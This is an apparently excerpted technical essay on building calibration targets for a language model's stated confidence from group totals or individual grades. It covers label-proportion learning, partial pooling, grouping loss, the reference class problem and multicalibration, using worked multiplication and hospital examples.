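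Totals can contain more information than their average. Suppose the same 1,000 problems are run many times with random sampling, and the total for each run is released. If every problem has a 30% chance of success in each run, independently of the others, the totals have a variance of 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 210. If the chances are 90% for 200 easy problems and 15% for 800 hard ones, the average is still 300, but the variance is only 120. Given those counts and a single accuracy for each type, only 90% and 15% produce that average and variance. *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a training loss on a related idea. The loss matches the average prediction to the share, as before, and also matches statistics about pairs and larger sets of examples. In the paper's tests on images, this method had a higher average accuracy than ten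 other methods in all nine combinations of dataset and bag type.

### Why it matters how the groups were formed

If the hospital releases only the percentage of correct answers for each department and the developer copies those percentages, every cardiology question gets the same label. The model can usually tell from a question's text that it is about cardiology, so it learns to state cardiology's average. More questions don't help, because the labels never differ within cardiology. Combining totals for overlapping attributes, such as department and question length, can restore some of the detail. *Learning from Aggregated Data* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2023) proves that for certain simple models nothing is lost.

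The hospital could instead shuffle all its questions into random bags of ten and release the share for each bag. This seems less useful, since a random bag has no meaning, but it preserves information about individual questions. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the model answers question *x* correctly, *p̄* its overall accuracy and *k* the size of the bags. The share for *x*'s bag is the outcome for *x* plus the outcomes for *k* − 1 random companions, divided by *k*. On average, each companion contributes *p̄*. The expected label of *x* is therefore

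*p*(*x*)/*k* + (*k* − 1)*p̄*/*k*.

For an easy multiplication in a bag of ten, the expected label is 0.9/10 + 9 × 0.3/10 = 0.36. For a hard one it is 0.285. The gap has shrunk from 75 points to 7.5, but we can undo the shrinkage by multiplying the expected label by *k* and subtracting (*k* − 1)*p̄*. We get the overall accuracy *p̄* by averaging all the shares. For the easy problem, this gives 10 × 0.36 − 9 × 0.3 = 0.9. Busa-Fekete and colleagues derive this correction for any loss function.

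Without the correction, a model that learned these averages would give 36% confidence on problems it gets right 90% of the time and 28.5% on problems it gets right 15% of the time. Its ECE would be about 0.22, but its AUROC would be the same as that of a model that gives 90% and 15%, because both rank the problems the same way. A model that gives a flat 30% on every problem would have a low ECE but wouldn't rank the problems at all.

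Training on these shares as written labels has the same problem as training on written grades if the model always outputs the most likely label. The most common share in a bag of ten is 30% for both easy and hard problems, so the model would output 30% for both. The developer would have to average the possible shares, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, and then apply the correction.

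Correcting the labels before training doesn't work well either. For a bag with four correct answers, the corrected label is 10 × 0.4 − 2.7 = 1.3, which would train the model to report 130% confidence.

The correction also relies on the companions being random. If an easy problem's bag contains only easy problems, its expected label is 0.9, and the formula gives 10 × 0.9 − 2.7 = 6.3. Ma and colleagues point out that real groups are rarely random. For instance, voters in the same region often have similar views, and advertising platforms group users by category.

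### The price in variance

The companions' outcomes average out only over many bags. In any one bag they add noise, which the correction multiplies by *k*. For an easy multiplication, an individual grade has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A corrected label has a variance of 1.98, because each of the nine companions adds 0.21. To estimate the accuracy on easy problems with a standard error of 5 points, a developer needs 36 individual grades or 792 corrected labels from separate bags.

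A careless version of the correction has much higher variance. It turns the share into a random grade for each question, so that a share of 40% becomes "right" with probability 0.4, and then corrects that grade. For the same easy problem, the variance is 100 × 0.36 × 0.64, or about 23. Busa-Fekete and colleagues show that this variance grows with the square of the bag size, while the variance from using the share itself grows only in proportion to the bag size.

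Accounting for the other problems in a bag can also improve the estimate. A bag with four easy problems instead of the usual two should have a higher share of correct answers. If we divide the 1,000 multiplications into 100 random bags and regress the bag totals on the number of easy problems in each, the standard error of the estimated accuracy gap between easy and hard problems is about 9 points, against 2.5 points with individual grades. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, matching the precision of individual grades would take about twelve times as many problems.

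This is close to the best possible in general. In *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions*, Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues (2025) prove that under squared error, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the bag size. No method can improve on that rate when the class of models includes the true probabilities. Their loss compares each bag's total with the sum of the model's predictions, after subtracting the overall averages from both.

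A biased method can predict better than an unbiased one when data are scarce. Javanmard and colleagues compared uncorrected copying with matching for linear models on random bags. By their formulas, with ten examples per bag and 20 per feature, matching is unbiased but has 190 times the variance of copying. Copying learns only about a tenth of each effect, so it loses about 81% of the signal, measured in squared error. It still predicts better when the signal is less than about 1.2 times as strong as the noise. The paper also proposes a loss between the two, with an adjustable penalty for differing predictions within a bag.

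Neural networks can behave differently from what these theories predict. Ma and colleagues tested Busa-Fekete and colleagues' correction on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset, using bags of 16 images. It reached only 33% accuracy with random bags, where the theory should apply, and 11% with bags of similar images, which is about as good as guessing. Proportion matching reached 93% with both. Accuracy measures only how often the network picks the right class, so a method with high accuracy could still give poor probabilities.

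Ma and colleagues attribute the collapse to negative losses, which can arise in cases like the bag with four correct answers. A corrected label of 1.3 puts a weight of 1.3 on the loss for "right" and −0.3 on the loss for "wrong". Under the usual logarithmic loss, the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%, and the negative weight turns that penalty into an unlimited reward. Training will push a network that can memorize its bags towards that reward. Squared error is safer for this correction because the reward is bounded, though a network that memorizes the bag would still move towards 100%.

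## How fine should the groups be?

A developer with a grade for every answer can divide the questions as finely as they like, down to groups of one. Smaller groups describe each question better, but each label then depends on fewer grades, so chance affects it more. Pooling and splitting can both worsen the Brier score, and a split is worth making when it would worsen the score less than pooling would.

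### What pooling and splitting cost

Suppose the model's true accuracy in a cell is *p*, and every question in the cell gets the label *t*. If the model learns to state *t*, its expected Brier score on new questions from that cell is

(*p* − *t*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

This is the earlier formula for the expected penalty, and only the first term depends on the label.

Pooling gives every cell the overall accuracy *p̄* as its label. The first term then averages to the variance of true accuracy between cells. In the multiplication example, a fifth of the problems have an accuracy of 90% and the rest 15%, so the variance is

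0.2 × (0.9 − 0.3)² + 0.8 × (0.15 − 0.3)² = 0.09.

That is the whole difference between the score of a flat 30% (0.21) and the score of the two true accuracies (0.12).

Splitting avoids this penalty, but the developer has to estimate each cell's accuracy from *n* graded answers. The estimate is right on average, with a mean squared error of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. *p*(1 − *p*) averages 0.12 over the multiplications, so the split labels have an expected score of 0.12 + 0.12/*n*.

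Suppose the developer sorts the problems into 100 small types of equal size, 20 of them easy and 80 hard, without knowing which are which. The overall accuracy comes from so many answers that its error hardly matters. Splitting scores 0.24 with one graded answer per type and 0.18 with two, compared with 0.21 for pooling (lower scores are better). The break-even point is 0.12/0.09, or about 1.3 answers per type.

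A small number of answers is enough here because the two accuracies, 90% and 15%, are far apart. If half the types had an accuracy of 32% and the other half 28%, the variance between them would be only 0.0004, while *p*(1 − *p*) would average about 0.21. Splitting would then need about 524 graded answers per type to break even. With only two types, the break-even point falls to about 262 because the pooled label also has noticeable sampling error. Pooling the 32% and 28% types adds only 0.0004 to the squared error, whereas splitting them with 20 answers per type adds about 0.01. Pooling is therefore safer when a developer is unsure about a small difference.

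The best number of cells also grows more slowly than the data, at least in a case that Sun, Song and Hero (2023) analyze in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*. They sort *N* answers by the model's own confidence into *B* bins of equal size, and replace each confidence with the accuracy of its bin. Each bin holds *N*/*B* answers, so noise in the measured accuracies adds roughly *B*/*N* to the squared error. If accuracy changes smoothly with confidence, ignoring the differences within bins adds roughly 1/*B*². The total is smallest when *B* grows with the cube root of *N*, leaving out logarithmic factors. With eight times as many answers, the best number of bins only doubles, and each bin holds four times as many answers. This rate depends on neighbouring bins being similar, so it doesn't carry over to groups with no natural order, such as cardiology and tax law.

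### Why calibration can't choose the groups

If each label equals the true accuracy of its cell, the labels are calibrated however the problems are grouped, even if they are grouped by font. But every question in a cell has the same label, so the labels don't help in deciding which answers within that cell to check.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a decomposition of the Brier score that separates the two properties. In the form that Sun and colleagues use,

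Brier score = variance of the outcomes − resolution + calibration error.

Resolution, also called sharpness, is the variance in accuracy across the model's stated confidence levels. The calibration error here is the mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy, unlike in ECE. Here are three of the models from the multiplication example.

| Stated confidence | Variance of outcomes | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score |
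|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% on every problem | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% on easy, 15% on hard | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0% on easy, 37.5% on hard | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The absurd model in the last row separates easy problems from hard ones as well as the good model does, so it has the same resolution, but its confidence levels are wrong.

*Grouping loss* measures the resolution that a model could have had but doesn't. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes it as the variation in true probability among cases with the same confidence score. The Brier score is the sum of calibration error, grouping loss and an irreducible loss that no forecaster could avoid. If problem type is the only useful information, the flat 30% has a grouping loss of 0.09 and an irreducible loss of 0.12.

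How much of the loss is irreducible depends on what information we allow. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model states 80% confidence in every answer and 80% of its answers are right. All the wrong answers come from confusing minutes with hours. The ECE is zero, but anyone who can recognize these conversion questions can predict every mistake, so the whole Brier score of 0.16 is grouping loss. With deterministic decoding, the same holds for any set of questions if we allow everything that the question determines, because that includes whether the answer is right. A developer can't hope to remove all of that loss, and the useful part is what can be explained by dividing the questions into recognizable groups.

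Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that any partition divides the grouping loss into two parts, the variance of true accuracy between cells and the variance left inside them. The variance between cells is therefore a lower limit on the grouping loss. Splitting the multiplications by type gives a lower limit of 0.09, and splitting them by the number of carries might give a higher one.

Small cells differ by luck even when their true accuracies are equal, which inflates estimates of this variance. With two graded answers for each of the 100 types, the observed variance between types would average about 0.15 instead of 0.09. The extra 0.06 is the splitting cost, 0.12/2. To remove it, Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtract *m*(1 − *m*)/(*n* − 1) for each cell, where *m* is the observed accuracy, and then correct slightly for the overall average. The subtracted term equals *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* on average,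 so the same data give estimates of both costs. The method needs at least two answers per cell, and the researchers suggest about a dozen.

Most of the image classifiers tested on paintings, toys and other unusual renderings of objects showed substantial grouping loss, even after their scores were recalibrated. They showed little or none on ordinary photographs. A text classifier also showed grouping loss on topics missing from its training, but not on familiar ones. Pooling may therefore do more harm when the questions differ from those the model was trained on.

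Language models have grouping loss too. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024), Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and computed its confidence from how consistent its answers were. Its confidence was close to its accuracy overall, and acceptably close for Americans and French people, but far off for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

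Dey and colleagues measured the loss from compressing information into one score. They trained predictors of correctness on four models' answer probabilities and internal activations, then restricted each predictor to use only the model's original confidence, with an output that could only rise as that confidence rose. On yes/no questions, the restriction raised the Brier score by 0.012 to 0.017 for all four models. But adding the activations to the answer probabilities clearly helped in only two of eight comparisons.

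Even a group made of a single question can hide differences in how much evidence the model had. For questions answered with varying amounts of evidence, *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) splits the error in confidence into an average error for each question and an error in how confidence changes with the evidence. It notes that calibration constrains only the average error. A label based on the question's average accuracy would be the same whether or not the model had seen the decisive document.

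### Partial pooling

The developer doesn't have to choose between a cell's own accuracy and the overall one. *Partial pooling*, or shrinkage, takes a weighted average of the two. Let *τ*² be the variance of true accuracy between cells and *σ*² the average of *p*(1 − *p*) within them. The weight on the cell's own accuracy is

*w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²/*n*),

and the overall accuracy gets the remaining 1 − *w*.

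Suppose the model answered two questions of some type, both correctly. The cell's own accuracy is 100%, which is hardly believable after two questions. For the multiplications, *τ*² is 0.09 and *σ*² is 0.12, so the calculation goes as follows:

- The noise in the cell's accuracy is 0.12/2 = 0.06.
- The weight is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.06) = 0.6.
- The target is 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 30% = 72%.

With 20 correct answers out of 20, the weight would be 0.94 and the target about 96%. If the true accuracies were as close as 32% and 28%, the weight after two answers would be 0.004 and the target would stay at about 30%.

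This weight minimizes the expected squared error among all fixed weights. The table compares the expected Brier scores on new questions for the 100 types of multiplication.

| Graded answers per type | Pooled | Split | Partly pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.210 | 0.240 | 0.171 |
| 2 | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.156 |
| 5 | 0.210 | 0.144 | 0.139 |
| 20 | 0.210 | 0.126 | 0.126 |

(The pooled column leaves out the small error in the overall accuracy.) Partial pooling helps most when each type has few grades, and makes almost no difference when each has 20.

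A developer who knew the full distribution of accuracies could make even better estimates. In this invented example, every type has an accuracy of either 90% or 15%. By Bayes' rule, a type with two correct answers out of two has a 90% chance of being an easy one, so its expected accuracy is 82.5%, while the simple formula gives 72%. But the simple formula uses only the average and spread of the accuracies, which are much easier to estimate than the full distribution.

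In practice, *τ*² and *σ*² have to be estimated from many cells together. A cell with two answers, both correct, shows no variation, so an estimate of *σ*² from that cell alone would be zero. The weight would then be 1, and the target would go back to 100%.

*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) tests this kind of estimate on language models. The paper measures accuracy by topic rather than producing training labels, but the estimation problem is the same. It shrinks each topic's estimate towards a regression's prediction rather than towards one overall average. The regression uses the topic's text, the model's confidence scores and the model's identity. The estimate for a topic with few questions therefore depends mostly on results from similar topics.

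They repeatedly drew small samples from large question sets and compared each estimate with the accuracy on the full set. On multiple-choice questions, the combined estimate's squared error was on average 30% lower than that of the topic's own accuracy and 20% lower than the regression's. The regression tended to be better for topics with 15 questions or fewer, and the topic's own accuracy for larger topics. The combined estimate stayed close to whichever was better. It did slightly worse than the topic's own accuracy on a set of text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, where the regression was very poor.

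### Choosing a partition without fooling oneself

All these comparisons use scores on new questions. On the answers that produced the labels, a finer partition never has a worse Brier score. With *n* answers per type, the expected score of the split labels on those answers is 0.12 − 0.12/*n*. With two answers per type, that is 0.06, compared with 0.18 on new questions. With one answer per type, it is zero, because each label equals the grade of the only answer behind it.

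Cheng (2009) argues in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* that this is another form of the reference class problem. His example is a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. To make her ordinary risk look small, she proposes women under fifty with no family history of cancer as the reference class. The defendant points out that she smokes. A class defined by everything known about her would contain only her.

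Statisticians face the same choice when they fit a curve to data. A curve with too many parameters (adjustable numbers) follows the random noise and predicts new cases badly, while one with too few misses the real pattern. Cheng regards narrow reference classes as overly complex models and broad ones as overly simple, and he proposes choosing between them with the criteria statisticians use to choose models. One of these, the Akaike Information Criterion, rewards fit and applies a penalty for each parameter. Since each cell has one label to estimate, a finer partition receives a larger penalty. In the multiplication example, the right penalty on the Brier score would be 0.24/*n*, the gap between the score on old answers and the score on new ones.

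Cheng accepts that nobody knows how to find the single best model. He says courts don't need to find it, because they only have to decide which side's proposed class is better. Similarly, a developer can compare the partitions they have thought of but can't rule out a better one.

In a reply, *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, Franklin (2010) agrees that statistics can help but prefers a simpler method. The developer would first find the relevant features, which are those that correlate with the outcome and don't merely repeat other features. The ideal class then contains the cases that share all these features with the case in question. This resembles Salmon's homogeneous class, except that Franklin considers only features for which there are data.

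The ideal class may be too small or empty, as it was for Alfred at the rodeo. Feature selection doesn't help in that case, because it leaves the problem of combining conflicting figures from wider classes, which Franklin considers unsolved. Partial pooling gives a usable number when the narrow class has a few members, but it can't show that the number is right for any one of them.

Franklin also doubts that models predict well because they have few parameters. Some good methods have many parameters but smooth their predictions by averaging over nearby cases. Statisticians usually decide how much to smooth by cross-validation, which means leaving out some of the data and checking how well the rest predicts it. A developer with thousands of graded answers can use cross-validation to choose between partitions, comparing their Brier scores on the answers left out. The dispute between Cheng and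 Franklin therefore matters less here, because both ultimately judge a class by its predictions, which the developer can check directly.

For example, Chen and colleagues grouped questions about who composed a song according to a language model's internal representation of each question. They formed the groups with a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data in two, then fitted a separate calibration curve to each group and tested the results on other questions. The figures below are for LLaMA-13B, on the paper's own scale, where lower is better.

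| Cells | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 26.5 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 26.0 | 0.5 |
| 32 | 25.4 | 0.7 |
| 64 | 25.9 | 1.3 |

Most of the improvement came from the first split. Beyond 32 cells, the Brier score rose again and the calibration error nearly doubled, as we would expect if the cells were getting too small. The differences after the first split are small, though, and the paper's final choice is eight cells.

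Searching through many partitions creates a further bias. Suppose the model is 30% accurate on every kind of problem, and a developer tries 100 irrelevant ways of dividing 1,000 graded answers into halves. The accuracy gap between two halves has a standard error of about 3 points, but the largest of 100 such gaps will typically be about 8 points. If the developer keeps that split, the labels will be about 34% and 26%, but the model's accuracy on new questions will be 30% in both groups.

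A penalty for each cell doesn't fix this, because all 100 splits have two cells and receive the same penalty. The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober described a more extreme version of the problem, which *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* examines. Someone could fit a complicated curve to the data and then present that exact curve as a model with no adjustable parameters, so that it incurs no penalty. A developer would do the same by choosing labels after seeing the grades and then treating them as if they had been fixed in advance.

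The usual remedy is to choose the partition using one part of the graded answers and measure the labels on another. Perez-Lebel and colleagues fit their decision tree on one half of the data and compute each cell's accuracy on the other. Fogliato and colleagues also swap the halves and repeat, so every answer contributes to the final estimates. If developers compare several partitions on the second part, they need a third part to score the winner fairly.

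Repeatedly searching for reference classes on which a model's predictions are wrong requires a lot of data. Roth and Tolbert discuss a procedure that searches this way and corrects the errors it finds. For one choice of error tolerances, their formula implies that taking fresh data at every step requires nearly a million examples, ignoring constant factors. Methods for reusing data safely reduce this to about 34,000.

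### Groups of one

A group can be as small as a single graded answer. Its accuracy is then 0 or 1, so the label is the grade. In the multiplication example, this label is the worst estimate of how reliable the model is on similar questions, with an expected score of 0.24. It can still work well as training data for a proper scoring rule, because the model doesn't have to copy each label separately.

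Suppose a network can tell whether a factor is a multiple of ten but can't otherwise distinguish the problems. Of the 200 easy examples, 180 have the label 1 and 20 have the label 0. The network has to state the same number *t* for all of them, so its average squared error is

0.9(1 − *t*)² + 0.1*t*²,

which is smallest at *t* = 0.9. By the same reasoning it states 15% for the hard problems. It has arrived at the two cell accuracies even though nobody told it about the cells. The reference class for an answer is the set of examples that the network can't tell apart from it, so the learner has chosen the class instead of the developer.

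If every example instead had the group label of 30%, the same network would state 30% for both types even though it can tell them apart.

Using single grades doesn't remove the trade-off between pooling and splitting. If the network treats *n* training examples as alike, its estimate for them still has an error of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. A network that can distinguish every training example could memorize the grades, and would then score perfectly in training and poorly on new questions. Developers control memorization by limiting the network's size or by stopping training when the score on held-out answers gets worse, and these choices indirectly determine how finely the examples are grouped.

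Group labels may therefore still be useful when data are scarce. A developer who knows that multiples of ten are easy can average over all 200 examples at once, while a network would have to learn from noisy grades that they are similar. But if the developer's groups are too coarse, more data won't correct the labels, whereas a network trained on the grades can learn finer distinctions as the data grow. Training experiments are needed to find out whether real networks do this.

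None of this is possible with only the totals, because the developer doesn't know which answers should get a 1. Assigning 300 ones at random among the 1,000 multiplications would only be group labelling with extra noise. The developer can merge the groups in the published totals but can't divide them, and has no individual grades to test a finer partition against. Any finer detail has to come from the methods for differently mixed or random groups.

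Partial pooling is still possible because it needs only the number of answers and the number correct in each group. If accuracy varied as much across a hospital's departments as it does across the types of multiplication, with the same average of 30%, a department with two correct answers out of two would still get a target of 72%.

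## Can targets agree with many overlapping groups at once?

So far, each question's target has come from a single group. But 30 × 30 is a square, a product of two multiples of ten and a two-digit multiplication, and the model's accuracy is different in each of these groups. A developer can look for targets that agree with every group on a list at once. The average target over the squares would then equal the model's accuracy on squares, the average over products of two multiples of ten would equal its accuracy on those products, and so on.

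The method comes from research on fairness. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) consider a bank that predicts who will repay a mortgage. If repayment is rare in some community, the bank can assign everyone there the community's low rate. Its predictions are then calibrated within the community, but they hurt the members who would have repaid. Group labelling does the same with questions, assigning each one its group's rate.

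### Matching averages, or matching every confidence level

The weaker of two standards in that paper is now known as *multiaccuracy*. It requires the average confidence in each listed group to equal the group's accuracy, within some tolerance. On the thousand multiplications, a flat 30% confidence matches the accuracy on the whole set but is 60 points too low on the easy problems, so it fails if the list includes both groups.

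Multiaccuracy constrains only the average confidence in each group. Suppose the model states 100% confidence on half of the easy problems and 80% on the other half, but gets 90% right in each half. Its average confidence on easy problems is 90%, which matches its accuracy, but the difference in confidence between the halves is spurious, and a user would trust the answers in the first half too much.

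*Multicalibration* rules this out by requiring calibration inside every group. Among the legal questions answered with 80% confidence, 80% of the answers must be right, and the same must hold for questions in French and every other group on the list. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues exempt a small fraction of each group, because some confidence levels will have too few answers to check.

Roth and Tolbert reduce multicalibration to the single condition that the model's average prediction in each reference class must be close to the observed frequency. They allow the classes to depend on the model's own predictions, so "easy problems on which the model states 100%" can be a class. Multicalibration is then multiaccuracy for a longer list of groups. It also resembles Salmon's homogeneity, but it covers only a finite list of groups, which a developer can check with finite data.

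The guarantee covers only the groups on the list. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) examined answers about computer security that had 70% to 80% confidence after a correction by topic. About 75% of these answers were right, but accuracy was 50% when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers and 91% when it had not.

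### Correcting one group at a time

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm for multiaccuracy is short:

1. Start with any confidence for each question.
2. Find a group in which the average confidence differs from the accuracy by more than the tolerance.
3. Add the difference to every confidence in that group, cutting off anything below 0% or above 100%.
4. Repeat until there is no such group.

We can apply it to the multiplication problems. The list has two groups, the 200 easy problems and the whole set, and the tolerance is 1 point.

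| Group corrected | Shift in points | Easy problems | Hard problems | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | | 30% | 30% | 0.2100 |
| Easy | +60 | 90% | 30% | 0.1380 |
| All | −12 | 78% | 18% | 0.1236 |
| Easy | +12 | 90% | 18% | 0.1207 |
| All | −2.4 | 87.6% | 15.6% | 0.1201 |
| Easy | +2.4 | 90% | 15.6% | 0.1200 |

The first correction raises the targets for the easy problems to 90%, which raises the average over the whole set to 42%. The true average is 30%, so the next correction subtracts 12 points from every target. This makes the targets for the easy problems too low again, but by much less than before. Each round leaves a fifth of the previous error, and without a tolerance the targets would approach 90% for the easy problems and 15% for the rest.

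A correction can therefore undo part of an earlier one, but the Brier score still falls every time. Suppose a group contains a share *s* of the questions and its accuracy exceeds its average confidence by *δ*, which may be negative. For an answer with confidence *f* and grade *y*, the squared error after the shift is

(*y* − *f* − *δ*)² = (*y* − *f*)² − 2*δ*(*y* − *f*) + *δ*².

Over the group, *y* − *f* averages *δ*, so adding *δ* to each confidence changes the squared error by −2*δ*² + *δ*² = −*δ*² on average. The Brier score of the whole set therefore falls by *sδ*², where *s* is the group's share of the set. Clipping the confidences to the range from 0 to 1 may lower the score further but cannot raise it, since every grade is 0 or 1.

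In the table, the first correction gains 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.072 and the second gains 0.12² = 0.0144. If the corrections continue without a tolerance, their gains add up to 0.09, the entire difference between a flat 30% and the two true accuracies.

The same formula shows why the process must stop. If the tolerance is *α* and every group contains at least a share *γ* of the questions, each correction lowers the score by more than *α*²*γ*. The score starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below zero, so there can be at most 1/(*α*²*γ*) corrections. With a starting score of 0.21, a tolerance of 1 point and a smallest group of 20%, the limit is 10,500 corrections, though the example needed five.

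With two groups, a developer could have measured the easy and hard cells directly. But 20 overlapping groups can divide the questions into more than a million cells, most of them with no graded answers. The algorithm doesn't use those cells, and the limit on corrections doesn't depend on the number of groups. Unless a value was cut off along the way, a question's final target is its starting value plus the shifts of the groups it belongs to.

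Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated predictor can also have a squared error nearly as low as that of the best predictor in any class the developer chooses.

### What matching the groups leaves open

Alfred, the Canadian former scout at the rodeo, was hard to assign a rate because the rates for scouts and for Canadians didn't determine the rate for people who were both. Multiaccuracy has the same limitation. Suppose half of a model's questions are legal and half are in French, with a quarter of all questions in each combination. The model gets 75% of legal questions right, 50% of French ones and 60% overall. Starting from a target of 60% for every question, the corrections produce the targets in the second column. The last column gives accuracies that fit the same three figures.

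| Questions | Target | Possible true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Legal, in French | 65% | 55% |
| Legal, not in French | 85% | 95% |
| Not legal, in French | 35% | 45% |
| Neither | 55% | 45% |

The corrections treat the effects of the two groups as additive, so being in French lowers a question's target by 20 points whether or not the question is legal. In the last column, being in French lowers the figure by 40 points for legal questions and doesn't change it for the others. A developer with enough graded answers can add "legal questions in French" to the list of groups, and the algorithm will then correct the target for those questions.

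Multicalibration would catch the error without the extra group, because the legal questions with a target of 65% are exactly the ones in French, and only 55% of them are answered correctly. This works only because the starting targets already differ between the four types. If two types have the same target and their errors cancel in every listed group, multicalibration does not correct them.

### How many graded answers does this take?

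The developer has to measure the accuracy of every group on the list, but the number of graded answers needed per group grows slowly as groups are added. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 1,660 answers per group are enough to measure 100 groups with a 95% chance that every measurement is within 5 points of the true value. Measuring 10,000 groups takes about 2,580 answers per group, only about half again as many, because the chance of a large error in any one group falls exponentially as its sample grows.

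The rarity of the smallest group increases the required sample more than the number of groups does. If the smallest group contains 5% of the questions, collecting 1,660 answers from it by random sampling takes about 33,000 answers in total. At 1%, it takes 166,000. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' bound for multiaccuracy, the sample likewise grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, divided by *α*²*γ*.

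Their bound for multicalibration is much larger, with *α*^5.5 *γ*^1.5 in the denominator. Halving the tolerance takes about 45 times as much data, compared with four times for multiaccuracy. The main difficulty is that the classes aren't fixed in advance. Each correction changes some confidences, so "French questions answered with 70% confidence" means a different set of questions afterwards. If the developer keeps checking new sets against the same grades, some will look wrong by chance, as when someone searches through 100 irrelevant partitions.

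Computation can also be a bottleneck, because the algorithm may have to search the whole list of groups to find one that needs correcting. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, any method's worst-case running time must grow at least as fast as some power of the number of groups.

Recent work has found the smallest sample with which any method could keep each group's weighted error at or below a limit, *ε*. A group's weighted error is its ECE multiplied by its share of all questions. Rare groups count for little because a group with 1% of the questions can never have a weighted error above 0.01, however wrong its targets are.

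| Standard | Sample grows as | Effect of halving *ε* |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration on the whole set | 1/*ε*² | 4 times the data |
| Calibration on the whole set plus multiaccuracy, randomized | 1/*ε*^2.5 | 5.7 times |
| Calibration on the whole set plus multiaccuracy, fixed | 1/*ε*^2.67 | 6.3 times |
| Multicalibration | 1/*ε*³ | 8 times |

(The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and assumes that the list of groups isn't enormous.)

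The first and last rows come from *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026). Calibration on the whole set takes few graded answers because labeling every question with the overall accuracy achieves it, like the 30% label for every multiplication. The cube for multicalibration comes from a trade-off like the one Sun and colleagues analyzed for bins. With *K* confidence levels and *n* graded answers, rounding adds an error of about 1/*K* and noise adds about √(*K*/*n*). The two balance when *K* is the cube root of *n*. The error is then about *n*^(−1/3), so an error of *ε* takes about 1/*ε*³ answers. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves that no method can improve on this rate in general. But if the list of groups stays fixed while *ε* shrinks, measuring every cell takes only about 1/*ε*² answers, because the number of cells stays fixed too. Three groups, for example,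 make at most eight cells.

The middle rows are for a compromise in which the targets are calibrated overall and multiaccurate on the list. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, explain why even this requires more answers than either property alone. Checking calibration takes many answers at each confidence level, so it is easier with few levels, but the targets may need many levels to follow differences between groups. Gibbs and Tibshirani proved that fixed targets need at least 1/*ε*^2.5 answers. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, then found the exact rates in the table, which are lower if the predictor may randomize.

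A randomized predictor can give the same question different confidences on different occasions, which is awkward for a training label. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) shows that a fixed predictor can avoid this and still achieve the 1/*ε*³ rate for multicalibration. Earlier fixed predictors needed about 1/*ε*⁶.

Some tasks have partial marks instead of right-or-wrong grades, and a developer might want the model to state both the expected mark and how far the actual mark typically deviates from it. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, show that multicalibrating both numbers raises the number of samples needed to the order of 1/*ε*⁴.

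### What a developer can do with totals only

The algorithm for multiaccuracy uses the grades only to count the correct answers in each group, so a developer who has those totals and knows which questions they cover can run it without seeing individual grades. If a hospital publishes the percentage of correct answers by department and by question length, the developer can find targets that match all of these figures at once. A developer who starts with the same confidence for every question can also calculate the Brier score. The overall accuracy determines its starting value, and each correction lowers it by *sδ*², as long as no confidence has to be clipped to stay between 0 and 1.

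Multicalibration needs a total for each group at each confidence level. With 20 departments and ten levels, the hospital would have to count correct answers in 200 cells instead of 20. It would need the developer's current confidences to form those cells. It would also have to recount whenever a correction moved answers to another level, so publishing a single table of totals wouldn't be enough.

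The hospital could instead answer requests as they came up. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' multicalibration algorithm works this way. It submits its current average for a cell and learns either that the average is close enough or roughly what it should be. Exact answers could reveal individual grades, because subtracting two totals that differ by one question gives that question's grade. The researchers answer the requests using differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of any single record. They use it so that the algorithm can safely reuse a small sample, but it would also help protect the grades.

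### Does ordinary training already do this?

A network trained on individual grades can learn on its own that multiples of ten are easy. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which minimizing squared error produces multicalibration without a separate correction step.

If a network is miscalibrated on some group that a small network with *k* nodes can recognize, attaching the small network as a correction would lower the loss, by the argument for the Brier score above. So a network with *k* more nodes could do noticeably better. But the lowest achievable loss never rises with size and always lies between 0 and 1, so it can drop noticeably at only a few sizes. At every other size, a network with nearly the lowest possible loss can't have this kind of miscalibration.

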